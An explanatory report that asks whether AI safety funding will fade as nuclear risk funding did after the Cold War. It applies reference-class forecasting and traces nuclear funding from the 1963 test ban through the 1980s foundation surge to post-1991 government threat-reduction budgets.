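# Whether AI safety funding will fade as nuclear risk funding did

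## What is being compared, and how past cases inform a forecast

Nuclear risk funding is money spent to lower the chance of nuclear war, or of the theft or spread of nuclear weapons. AI safety funding is money spent to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. After the Cold War ended in 1991, public and private interest in preventing nuclear war shrank, but the world still had about 16,300 warheads more than two decades later, according to *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some people take this history as a warning that AI safety funding will also fade while the danger remains.

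Whether AI safety funding lasts matters to anyone making a long commitment. Someone who trains now to test AI systems for dangerous abilities will still want an employer in 2040. An institute that uses a surge of grants to hire permanent staff has to dismiss them if the surge passes, and a foundation board or finance ministry setting a budget has to guess whether others will keep paying their part. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donor money depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since sold shares to the public. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* described nonprofits preparing to expand because they expect donations to follow. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of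 theirs.

Nuclear risk work offers an example of the opposite condition. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, by the philanthropic adviser Longview, reports that a consortium of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications in its first grant round. The consortium awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in proposals it thought promising.

### Where the money comes from

Nuclear risk funding has three main sources of very different sizes. Governments pay for threat reduction, meaning programmes that dismantle weapons, secure nuclear material and employ weapons scientists, often in another country. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency of the Energy Department, runs much of this work. Its nonproliferation account received $2.37 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear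 Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That account is somewhat broader than threat reduction, since it also covers research on detecting foreign weapons programmes and teams that respond to nuclear emergencies.

The agency that handles American nonproliferation work also builds and maintains the country's warheads. Nuclear risk funding doesn't include spending on warheads, and leaving it out makes a large difference to any total. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $98 billion for nuclear weapons in the government's latest request, about forty times the request for nonproliferation.

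Private foundations give far less. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated their nuclear grants at about $47 million a year. These grants pay for policy research, graduate training, advocacy and "track II diplomacy", in which analysts meet current and former officials, often from rival states. GiveWell believed that government support for these activities was limited at most. Foundation grants therefore matter more than their size suggests, because a larger threat-reduction budget does not replace them.

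The remaining source is the dues that states pay to international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and also promotes nuclear power and nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. Members owe these sums but may not pay them. In June 2026 the European Union complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half of the members had not paid their contributions and that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August.

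Taken together, nuclear risk funding runs to a few billion dollars a year, nearly all of it from governments.

AI safety funding also has three sources. Individual donors and foundations support nonprofits and university researchers. Governments give research grants and run AI security or safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. AI companies fund their own safety teams. Company funding has no obvious nuclear counterpart, since states own the weapons. It is also the hardest to count, because research that makes a model safer often makes it a better product too. Donors alone give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but nobody has an exact figure. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory for people seeking grants, warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information and that some money may appear in more than one row.

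### From past cases to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued in *Intuitive Prediction* that people rely too heavily on the details of the case they are forecasting and neglect what happened in similar cases. To forecast whether a project or a field will last, people usually study details such as who supports it, what the supporters have promised, and what might go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called these details singular information, and the record of similar cases distributional information. Their work led to a method called reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can inform a forecast, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class.

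*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this but still guessed optimistically. The team took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result.

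The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases, which Flyvbjerg says should be broad enough for statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the cases to be truly comparable. The forecaster then finds the spread of outcomes in the class, including the base rate of the outcome in question. This gives a starting forecast, which Kahneman described in McKinsey Quarterly as the prediction to make when one knows nothing about a case except its category. Finally, the forecaster adjusts the starting forecast for known differences between the new case and the class.

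Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for the size of that adjustment. Suppose an editor, impressed by a manuscript, expects it to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that the editor, given two manuscripts, can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Since guessing would succeed half the time, they convert the success rate *p* into a score of 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect foresight. Here the score is 0.6, and the forecast keeps 60% of the gap between the editor's estimate and the average:

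4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

An editor whose impressions had no connection with sales should forecast 4,000 for every book. The same reasoning applies to the width of the forecast range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case equals the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, so a forecaster with moderate insight into AI donors should give a range nearly as wide as the spread of past cases.

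For AI safety funding, the differences worth adjusting for are the conditions that could have sustained or eroded nuclear money:

- **Treaty milestone:** the signing or entry into force of an agreement that the public takes as progress on the danger. It may persuade people that the problem is in hand.
- **Institutionalization:** the placing of work in laws, agencies, permanent staff and recurring budgets, so that it no longer depends on current attention.
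- **Funder concentration:** the share of a field's money that comes from its largest one or few sources. By Toma's figures the MacArthur Foundation supplied about $15 million of the $47 million a year that foundations gave to nuclear work, or nearly a third.
- **Funder exit:** a donor's decision to stop supporting a whole field, often with a last round of closing grants.
- **Equity exposure:** the degree to which a donor's ability to give depends on the price of particular company shares.

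Each of these should change the forecast only as far as there is evidence that it changed outcomes in other cases. It is easy to adjust too much, because knowing a case well makes it look unique. Kahneman and Tversky listed this sense of uniqueness among the reasons people ignore the record of past cases.

The choice of reference class can determine the forecast before the forecaster makes any adjustments. A new book belongs with books by the same author, books on the same subject and books of the same general type, and these groups may have quite different average sales. *Reference class forecasting* calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which one person compares a manuscript with books, which take a year to write, and another compares it with cookbooks, which take five. The same disagreement can arise over AI safety. Someone who classes it with causes that relied on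 grants from a few foundations will find the nuclear precedent alarming. Someone who classes it with government programmes that acquired their own agencies and budget lines will think it much more secure, because American threat-reduction budgets grew for about two decades after 1991. A third forecaster might compare it with safety work attached to a growing industry, such as aviation, and never consult the nuclear record.

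When the cases in a class look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy is to forecast a different quantity. Development costs for two unrelated technologies have little in common, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget may be comparable. Similarly, a field that receives billions from governments is hard to compare in dollars with one that receives hundreds of millions from donors, but we can compare the percentage each lost from its highest year and how long it took to recover.

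A more serious difficulty is that nuclear risk is only one field. Flyvbjerg asks for reliable data on enough past cases to support a statistical conclusion. One field can't provide a base rate, even if its three sources of money count as three cases, because they shared the same wars, treaties and presidents. The nuclear record can still provide evidence about causes, such as whether money fell after a treaty or after one donor left. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both cautions apply to AI and are reasons to widen the forecast in both directions, since an unprecedented technology could lead to unprecedented growth in funding as easily as to an unprecedented collapse.

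### What counts as a fade

A fade is a lasting fall in funding after inflation, or funding growth that is slower than the growth of the risk. One bad year or a gap between two large grants does not count. Identifying a fade takes several measurements, because a budget can show a fade on one measure but not on another.

The simplest correction is for inflation. Nominal money is the number of dollars or euros in the budget, and real money is what they buy after inflation. The distinction mattered in the IAEA's current budget. The agency's secretariat proposed "zero real growth", which would have raised the budget just enough to match rising costs. Member states agreed instead to "zero nominal growth", the same number of euros as in 2025. The difference came to 3.8% a year, or €51 million over two years, though the headline figure did not fall.

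The American budget is a similar case. The government asked for 1% more nonproliferation money for fiscal year 2027, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts 2025 inflation at 2.7%. If prices keep rising at that pace, the increase is a real fall of nearly 2%. Within the total, core nonproliferation programmes would lose 10% and counterterrorism and emergency response would gain 29%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether nuclear risk funding is roughly level or falling sharply therefore depends partly on how much of the emergency work one counts as prevention.

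Another measure is the peak-to-trough decline, which is how far real funding falls from its highest year to the lowest year after it. This catches a decline that comparing the first and last years would miss. It can also exaggerate, because a field that had one exceptional year will seem to have collapsed when its funding has only returned to normal, so it helps to check whether the peak was unusual before citing the decline.

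Funding relative to the danger is the hardest to measure. Toma argued in 2022 that nuclear threats had grown since 2015 while funding had shrunk, and pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms treaty, tension over Taiwan and the programmes of Iran and North Korea. If that is right, funding would have fallen relative to the danger even if budgets had stayed level. But Toma was writing to persuade new donors to enter the field, and danger has no agreed unit. When GiveWell surveyed the field, warhead numbers had fallen greatly since the Cold War. GiveWell believed that the risk of global escalation had fallen too, though some of the people it interviewed thought that total nuclear risk had risen. A claim that funding has fallen behind the danger therefore needs to state how it measures danger, such as by the number of sites to guard or AI models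 to test.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A field receives $100 million in its first year, $150 million five years later and $120 million five years after that. Prices rise by 3% a year, and the number of AI systems that need testing grows from 50 to 100 over the decade.

| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in current dollars | $100 million | $150 million | $120 million |
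| Budget in starting-year dollars | $100 million | $129 million | $89 million |
| Systems that need testing | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Real money per system | $2.0 million | $1.7 million | $0.9 million |

The field's budget has grown by 20% in nominal terms over ten years. Adjusted for inflation, it is 11% below where it started and 31% below its peak, and the field has 55% less to spend on each system. Real funding per system was already falling in year 5, when the budget was at its peak and the field would have felt well funded.

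### The claim about nuclear money

People who draw the parallel with AI usually say that nuclear funding declined after the Cold War. To test that claim, we need to know whose funding declined and by which measure. In 2011, the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, wrote that funding for nuclear weapons work had "declined significantly relative to other issue areas" (quoted by GiveWell). This describes nuclear work's share of foundation grants, which can fall while the dollars hold steady if donors add money for civil wars and regional conflicts, which the group gave as one reason for the change.

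Adding all the sources together would not answer the question either. Foundation grants of $47 million equal about 2% of the American nonproliferation account alone, so the total would barely change if every foundation left. The effect on people would be much larger. Toma expected the MacArthur Foundation's departure by itself to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The claim needs to be checked separately for each source, because after 1991 government threat-reduction budgets grew while foundations left in stages.

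## 1957–1991: Public alarm, arms control treaties and the loss of interest that followed

Most of the foundations that left the nuclear field after 1991 had entered it in the 1980s, during the second of two waves of public alarm about nuclear war. The first wave, which produced a mass campaign from 1957, ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests. For about the next fifteen years, few Americans outside government thought much about nuclear weapons, although the superpowers kept building them. If the treaty caused that loss of interest, a reassuring agreement about AI might similarly reduce AI safety funding.

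### Fallout and the test ban

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive dust, or fallout, far beyond the test site. American tests in 1954 scattered it over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and poisoned Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive metal that collects in bones, began to appear in American wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign that grew out of these fears. In 1957 peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which relied on newspaper advertisements and famous sponsors. Thousands came to its rally in New York in May 1960. Students who found SANE too cautious formed their own groups, and in February 1962 about 5,000 of them marched and lobbied in Washington.

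The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Senate approved it on September 24, and the antinuclear campaign collapsed within months. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

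The weapons programmes did not slow down after the 1963 treaty. The physicist Bernard Feld later called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though a moratorium had stopped testing for almost three of those earlier years. American engineers also learned to put as many as sixteen separately aimed warheads on one missile.

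### Why the quiet followed

Boyer begins by discounting two popular explanations. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton held that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, and other writers blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer accepted that both played some part. But both were also present in the late 1950s, when people marched, so neither can explain why they stopped. Boyer proposed five other causes:

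- Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with Moscow did improve, so war seemed less likely.
- The danger became less vivid once tests moved underground and civil defence drills faded.
- Hopes for cheap nuclear power offset the fear of nuclear weapons.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed to prevent their own use.
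- The Vietnam War and the New Left, a radical student movement, drew activists away.

Boyer's test of timing also counts against two of these explanations. Nuclear power gathered momentum only in the mid-1960s, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave deterrence theory its best-known public statement in 1967. Both came too late to explain why public interest collapsed in 1964, though they may have helped to keep it low.

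Vietnam is a more serious rival to the treaty as an explanation for the loss of interest. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important national problems, 63% of people mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on the agenda, and the other items concerned Vietnam and related matters. But the major American escalation came in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union broke up.

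*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects Gallup figures which also show that interest in foreign dangers collapsed before Vietnam could have drawn attention away from nuclear weapons. In December 1962, 61% of the answers to a question about the country's most important problem concerned international relations. The share fell to 20% by June 1964, then rose to 56% by July 1965 as the war in Vietnam grew. The war is therefore a better explanation for how long the loss of interest lasted than for why it began. Even so, the end of the war did not quickly revive the nuclear issue. In 1976, a year after the last Americans left Saigon, Norman Cousins, who had helped to lead SANE, was still complaining that hardly anyone talked about nuclear stockpiles.

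The treaty moved tests underground, so that move is not a separate explanation for the loss of interest. It also solved the problem of strontium in milk, and parents who had joined the campaign because of it had little reason to continue. People who had joined to prevent nuclear war had gained much less.

It is harder to separate the treaty from the general improvement in relations with Moscow. Gallup asked repeatedly whether "we are likely to get into another world war" within five years. Smith's tables include these results:

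| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% | Testing moratorium in force |
| September 1961 | 53% | Crisis over Berlin |
| April 1963 | 24% | Months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | 21 months after Senate approval of the test ban |

The expectation of war more than halved before negotiators agreed on the treaty. Smith links the low figure in April 1963 to the outcome of the missile crisis in October 1962, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw nuclear missiles from Cuba. The expectation of war had risen again by 1965, but the campaign against nuclear weapons did not revive.

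Some evidence does connect the test ban treaty with the activists' departure. Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left organization, cited the test ban in a 1963 manifesto. The group argued that the government's managers were rational enough to avoid nuclear war, and that radicals should concentrate on poverty and on smaller wars abroad. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that public attention had turned elsewhere. He named the treaty as a reason, along with the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow.

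Other evidence suggests that the treaty alone would not have calmed the public. Around 200,000 people in 13 countries joined antinuclear marches in the spring of 1962. By 1964 the number had risen to half a million in 20 countries, despite worldwide news coverage of the treaty. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 American opinion surveys and found that the public knew and cared roughly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about arms control talks or agreements. Graham concluded that the public formed its views from events in the news rather than from the policy elite. That makes the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis a more likely cause of public calm than the terms of a treaty. Many campaigners were also tired after a decade of work, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

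The treaty was probably one of several causes of the loss of interest. Fear had already eased before the treaty, but the treaty gave activists a reasonable point to stop. The failure of a later agreement supports this view. In June 1979 the American and Soviet leaders signed SALT II, which would have limited long-range missiles and bombers. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Within three years the United States had a larger antinuclear movement than in 1962.

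### The freeze campaign and the foundations

Peace groups began to revive in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine attributes this to radioactive contamination from power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and renewed hostility between the superpowers. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "nuclear freeze" was easy to understand and applied equally to both sides. Its supporters held their first rally in 1981 and their largest in New York in 1982, and the Democratic Party used the freeze's language in its 1984 platform.

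Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, a hostile account by an association of mainly conservative donors, describes a few rich funders as central to the movement. It reports that the Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million on antinuclear groups from 1974 to 1982, or less than $1 million a year. That funding may have kept small organizations alive until the public was ready to join them, but most of the foundation money came later.

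The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves* reported in January 1986 that at least 74 foundations had given $52 million for the prevention of war in 1984. Their grants had grown by more than 200% since 1982, the year of the largest rally, which implies they gave no more than about $17 million that year. The article attributed the surge largely to the early Reagan administration, whose officials had talked about "limited" nuclear war while rapidly building up weapons.

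American consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold between 1984 and 2022, so $52 million in 1984 was worth roughly $146 million in 2022. Toma estimated nuclear grants in 2022 at $47 million a year, about a third as much. The 1984 figure may cover a wider range of peace work, so the true fall may be smaller. The fall is also much smaller if measured from 1982, before the surge.

Several of the largest funders arrived within a few years of one another:

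- **Ploughshares Fund (1981).** Sally Lilienthal, a civil liberties campaigner in San Francisco, founded it to pool donations and pass them on to disarmament groups.
- **Carnegie Corporation of New York (1983).** This foundation launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War a year after David Hamburg became its president. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* describes grants for arms control research, contacts with Soviet experts and briefings for members of Congress.
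- **MacArthur Foundation (1984).** Its peace and security programme came largely from the personal interest of one board member, Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.
- **John Merck Fund (1986).** This smaller foundation started with grants to think tanks, including Forsberg's. The John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* counts 482 grants worth $16.5 million from 1987 to 2001.

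The W. Alton Jones Foundation, endowed by an oil executive, also made preventing nuclear war one of its main purposes in the 1980s. Joan Kroc, heir to the McDonald's fortune, gave $6 million for a peace institute at the University of Notre Dame.

MacArthur soon became the largest of these donors. Ruth Adams, the programme's first director, gave out $133 million in seven years, or about $19 million a year. That was more than a third of what all the foundations had given in 1984. The field's dependence on one funder therefore began during its best years, and the departure of other donors only partly explains it.

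Few of these grants went to the movement that had raised the alarm. A survey by the Forum Institute, a Washington research group, found that almost three-quarters of the foundation money went to think tanks and similar experts, according to the Christian Science Monitor. "We don't consider ourselves part of the peace movement," said Arthur Singer of the Sloan Foundation. The Nation reported that the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank in Washington, received more than half of its funding in the early 1980s for work on foreign and military policy. Some funders came to doubt this emphasis. Fritz Mosher of Carnegie recalled asking who would pay attention to all the scholarship, and Carnegie then paid a magazine to explain the research to the public.

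Other fields also lost a donor when Carnegie entered. Education Week (1985) reported that Hamburg's trustees had ended grants under the foundation's existing programmes for higher education, schools, early childhood, public affairs and international work. Some of these subjects returned under new headings, but grantees could no longer count on the old programmes. A new president and a willing board had moved the foundation's money towards work on nuclear war in about a year, and a later president and board could move it away just as quickly.

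### What polls show about fear and money

Fear of war fell while these foundations were building their programmes. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 the share was 29%, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). The polls show the direction of opinion within each period, but not whether Americans were more afraid in 1983 than in September 1961, when the figure was 53%. The 1961 question covered five years and asked only whether war was likely, and either difference could have affected the answers.

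Questions about how likely war is also measure something different from questions about how important it is. In 1959, between 19% and 31% of Americans told Gallup they expected a world war within five years, and 64% called war the most urgent problem. In 1965, a larger share, 34%, expected war, but only 16% called it the most urgent problem. Some people worried about war in 1965 may have answered "Vietnam" instead. Even so, a belief that nuclear war had become impossible does not explain why fewer people named it.

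The public grew more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, a period that included the long quiet. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that the share of people rating their chances as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the 1980s. Several months after the Cuban crisis, Gallup asked people to imagine an all-out nuclear war and say what they thought their "own chances would be of living through it". According to *Facing Fear in America* (Lyons), 52% answered "poor", 37% "just 50-50" and 5% "very good".

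Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945. About 77% favoured a mutual nuclear freeze. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and very few joined or donated to an organization working on it. Fiske suggested that they did not expect their actions to make any difference. Researchers who studied American high school seniors distinguished "nuclear concern", how often someone worries, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation is coming. Powell, who describes their work in a master's thesis, notes that answers about the two followed different patterns. People who worry often are more likely to donate than those who have given up, but a poll about the likelihood of war mixes the two groups.

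Fear of nuclear war did affect how some people used their own money. In telephone surveys in 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save, even after the researchers allowed for age, income and other characteristics. Someone who doubts that there will be a future has a reason to spend more now, but won't necessarily donate to prevent a war.

Foundation funding was even less closely linked to public opinion. Grants rose steeply between 1982 and 1984, when many people were afraid, but MacArthur and the John Merck Fund started their programmes afterwards, when fear was already declining or about to decline. Foundations need time to hire staff, choose a strategy and approve grants that may run for several years, and their few trustees may not share the public's views. Two annual totals and a few poll results are too little data to estimate how long giving takes to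 respond to a change in opinion, but they suggest that public concern can start to fall years before funding does.

### What lasted from each cycle

The most durable product of the first wave was the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in September 1961. That month, 53% of Americans told Gallup that they expected a world war within five years. The agency had its own director, staff and budget, and a legal duty to advise the president and prepare for negotiations. Its staff kept their jobs after the marches stopped, and negotiations during those quieter years produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave the IAEA much of its inspection work, and the first SALT agreements of 1972.

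The agency lasted until 1999, when the government merged it into the State Department, but its survival did not guarantee that its work reduced the danger. One of its former advisers complained in 1974 that observers had begun to call superpower diplomacy "cosmetics" because grand treaties dealt with trivial or nonexistent threats. A permanent agency can keep expertise in government through public indifference, but elected leaders still decide what to do with that expertise.

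University centres also lasted, and their most important grants came while public interest was low. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been Kennedy's national security adviser and worried that nobody would replace the experts of the Second World War generation. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000. More than 400 research fellows passed through the Harvard centre over the next 25 years. Graham's thesis on public opinion is one example of the research supported in this way, and it acknowledges financial help from the Harvard centre, Ford and Carnegie.

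This is the clearest exception to the idea that money follows public alarm. Ford acted while the public was indifferent, because one well-placed person thought the field would otherwise lose its experts. The grants also show how hard it is to make such support permanent. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell a $500,000 endowment on condition that the university add $250,000 and contribute each year. Cornell's president also promised to look for more endowment money. Five years later a vice president warned in a memo that the university had not done so. The original endowment still produced income, but the other promises depended on administrators with other priorities and a donor that was no longer checking.

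In 1984, during the second wave, Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace and required it to spend at least a quarter of its funds on grants to other institutions. The new foundation programmes had larger budgets, but no law protected their grants.

Membership organizations were the most fragile. The Student Peace Union disappeared, and SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. In 1987 what remained of SANE merged with the freeze campaign, which had also shrunk a great deal since its largest rally.

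### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers under the treaty's counting rules. These agreements removed thousands of weapons, so the public had better reasons to relax than in 1963, when the test ban removed none.

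Neither treaty can have started the decline in public interest. The freeze campaign peaked about five years before the INF Treaty, and Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* dates the new period of apathy from the end of that campaign. As in 1963, the agreements came when fear was already receding, and they gave people reason to believe the problem was nearly solved.

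Meyer, who studies protest movements, observes that an issue's public visibility "bears no necessary relationship to its urgency or importance". Treaties can widen the gap between visibility and importance because the reductions continue for years after the signing. American and Soviet crews were still destroying INF missiles in 1991. START I entered into force only in December 1994 and gave the two sides seven years from then to complete their cuts.

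START I also required each side to destroy missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, but not warheads. Someone still had to store and guard the warheads that came off the missiles, along with the uranium and plutonium inside them. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in four new states. Much of the most expensive work of making those weapons safe, which the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped pay for, began after most of the public had lost interest.

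## 1991–2012: Government threat-reduction budgets grow after the Cold War

American spending on threat reduction grew after the Soviet Union broke up. Adjusted for inflation, the main Defense and Energy Department programmes together received about 65% more in 2012 than in 1992. Neither public concern nor foundation funding explains the growth, because the public paid little attention to nuclear weapons for most of this time and several foundations left the field. The money had a narrower purpose than the campaigns of the 1960s and 1980s. It paid for guarding and dismantling weapons abroad and did nothing to limit America's own arsenal.

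### How the Nunn-Lugar law passed

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow soon afterwards and left worried about who would control some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the country broke up. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects participants' accounts of the response. Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, proposed using defence money to secure Soviet weapons and fund humanitarian aid, environmental cleanup and housing for discharged officers. Many members of Congress saw this as foreign aid, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal in mid-November.

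Ashton Carter's team at Harvard had just finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how Soviet control over nuclear weapons might fail during a revolution or civil conflict. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had paid for the work. On November 19 Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, for a briefing. Carter then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' staff. Two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate approved the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12.

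The act at first provided no new money but let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million from its other accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The department spent little of this in the first year, because American officials first had to negotiate an agreement with each recipient country on customs rules and the legal protection of American staff. Congress allowed another $400 million in transfers for 1993 and then began to appropriate money specifically for the work. The Pentagon named the programme Cooperative Threat Reduction, though people still often call it Nunn-Lugar.

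Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly. Soskis treats the withdrawn proposal as a kind of control, since Congress considered the same problem twice within weeks and only the second attempt followed Carter's briefings. But the new bill also had a Republican sponsor and concentrated on weapons, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. One of them, deputy atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, told senators that the Soviet Union lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads. Nunn had also worried about the problem before hearing about the study. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

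### What $2 million in grants bought

Benedict (2004), who had directed MacArthur's peace and security programme, compared the nearly $8 billion the government had spent on threat reduction with the grants that had helped produce the idea: "Not a bad return for about $2 million in philanthropic investment." By then the government programme had dismantled more than 6,000 warheads and secured about 20% of Russia's warheads and nuclear material.

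The comparison implies that each dollar of grants led to $4,000 of public spending, but it counts the grants narrowly. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million that funded much of the research on cooperation with Moscow. Including that grant would reduce the ratio to about 1,100 to 1. Carnegie had also spent most of a decade paying for meetings where Nunn and Lugar got to know the experts. Counting everything that MacArthur's programme gave away in its first seven years reduces the ratio to about 60 to 1. That figure is too low, because most of those grants had other purposes, but there is no obvious way to separate the grants that mattered from the rest.

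The $8 billion is also a cost to taxpayers, so it does not measure what the grants achieved. The benefit was a lower chance that someone would steal or use a weapon, which is much harder to value. Senators, their staff and Soviet officials share the credit for it. Benedict was also describing a grant already known to have succeeded. Few of the other grants that foundations made to prevent war in the 1980s can have influenced a law of this size, and a fair estimate of the return would include the grants that had no effect.

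The foundations had kept a group of experts at work who knew both Soviet weapons and American senators. Nobody could have assembled such a group in the three months between the attempted coup and the vote. Government funding started quickly because private donors had supported these experts years before anyone knew what they would be needed for.

### The budgets after inflation

The table covers the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme and the Energy Department's work to protect nuclear material from theft, which includes radiation detectors at borders and ports. The original figures come from the Congressional Research Service and are converted into 2012 dollars using average consumer prices.

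| Fiscal year | Defense ($ million) | Energy ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 655 | 0 | 655 |
| 1996 | 439 | 102 | 541 |
| 2001 | 575 | 219 | 794 |
| 2004 | 548 | 316 | 864 |
| 2008 | 456 | 665 | 1,122 |
| 2012 | 508 | 570 | 1,078 |

(Rounding explains a small difference in one total.)

Total threat-reduction funding fell by 17% between 1992 and 1996, more than doubled by 2008 and then levelled off. All the growth came from the Energy Department, which had no such programme in 1992. The Defense Department's Nunn-Lugar programme never regained its first-year value and was still 22% below it in 2012, so looking at its budget alone would give the false impression that threat reduction had faded.

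The date of the peak depends on which programmes one includes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) counts work by four departments, including an Energy Department programme that removes bomb-grade uranium from civilian research reactors. By this broader count, spending reached about $1.65 billion in fiscal year 2013 and fell to $1.25 billion two years later.

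Some of the money had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In fiscal year 2004, about 44% of the Defense programme went to a plant for destroying Russian chemical weapons. In 2012, about half went to work on dangerous pathogens. Without the pathogen work, the 2012 total in the table would be about $820 million, still 25% above the 1992 figure.

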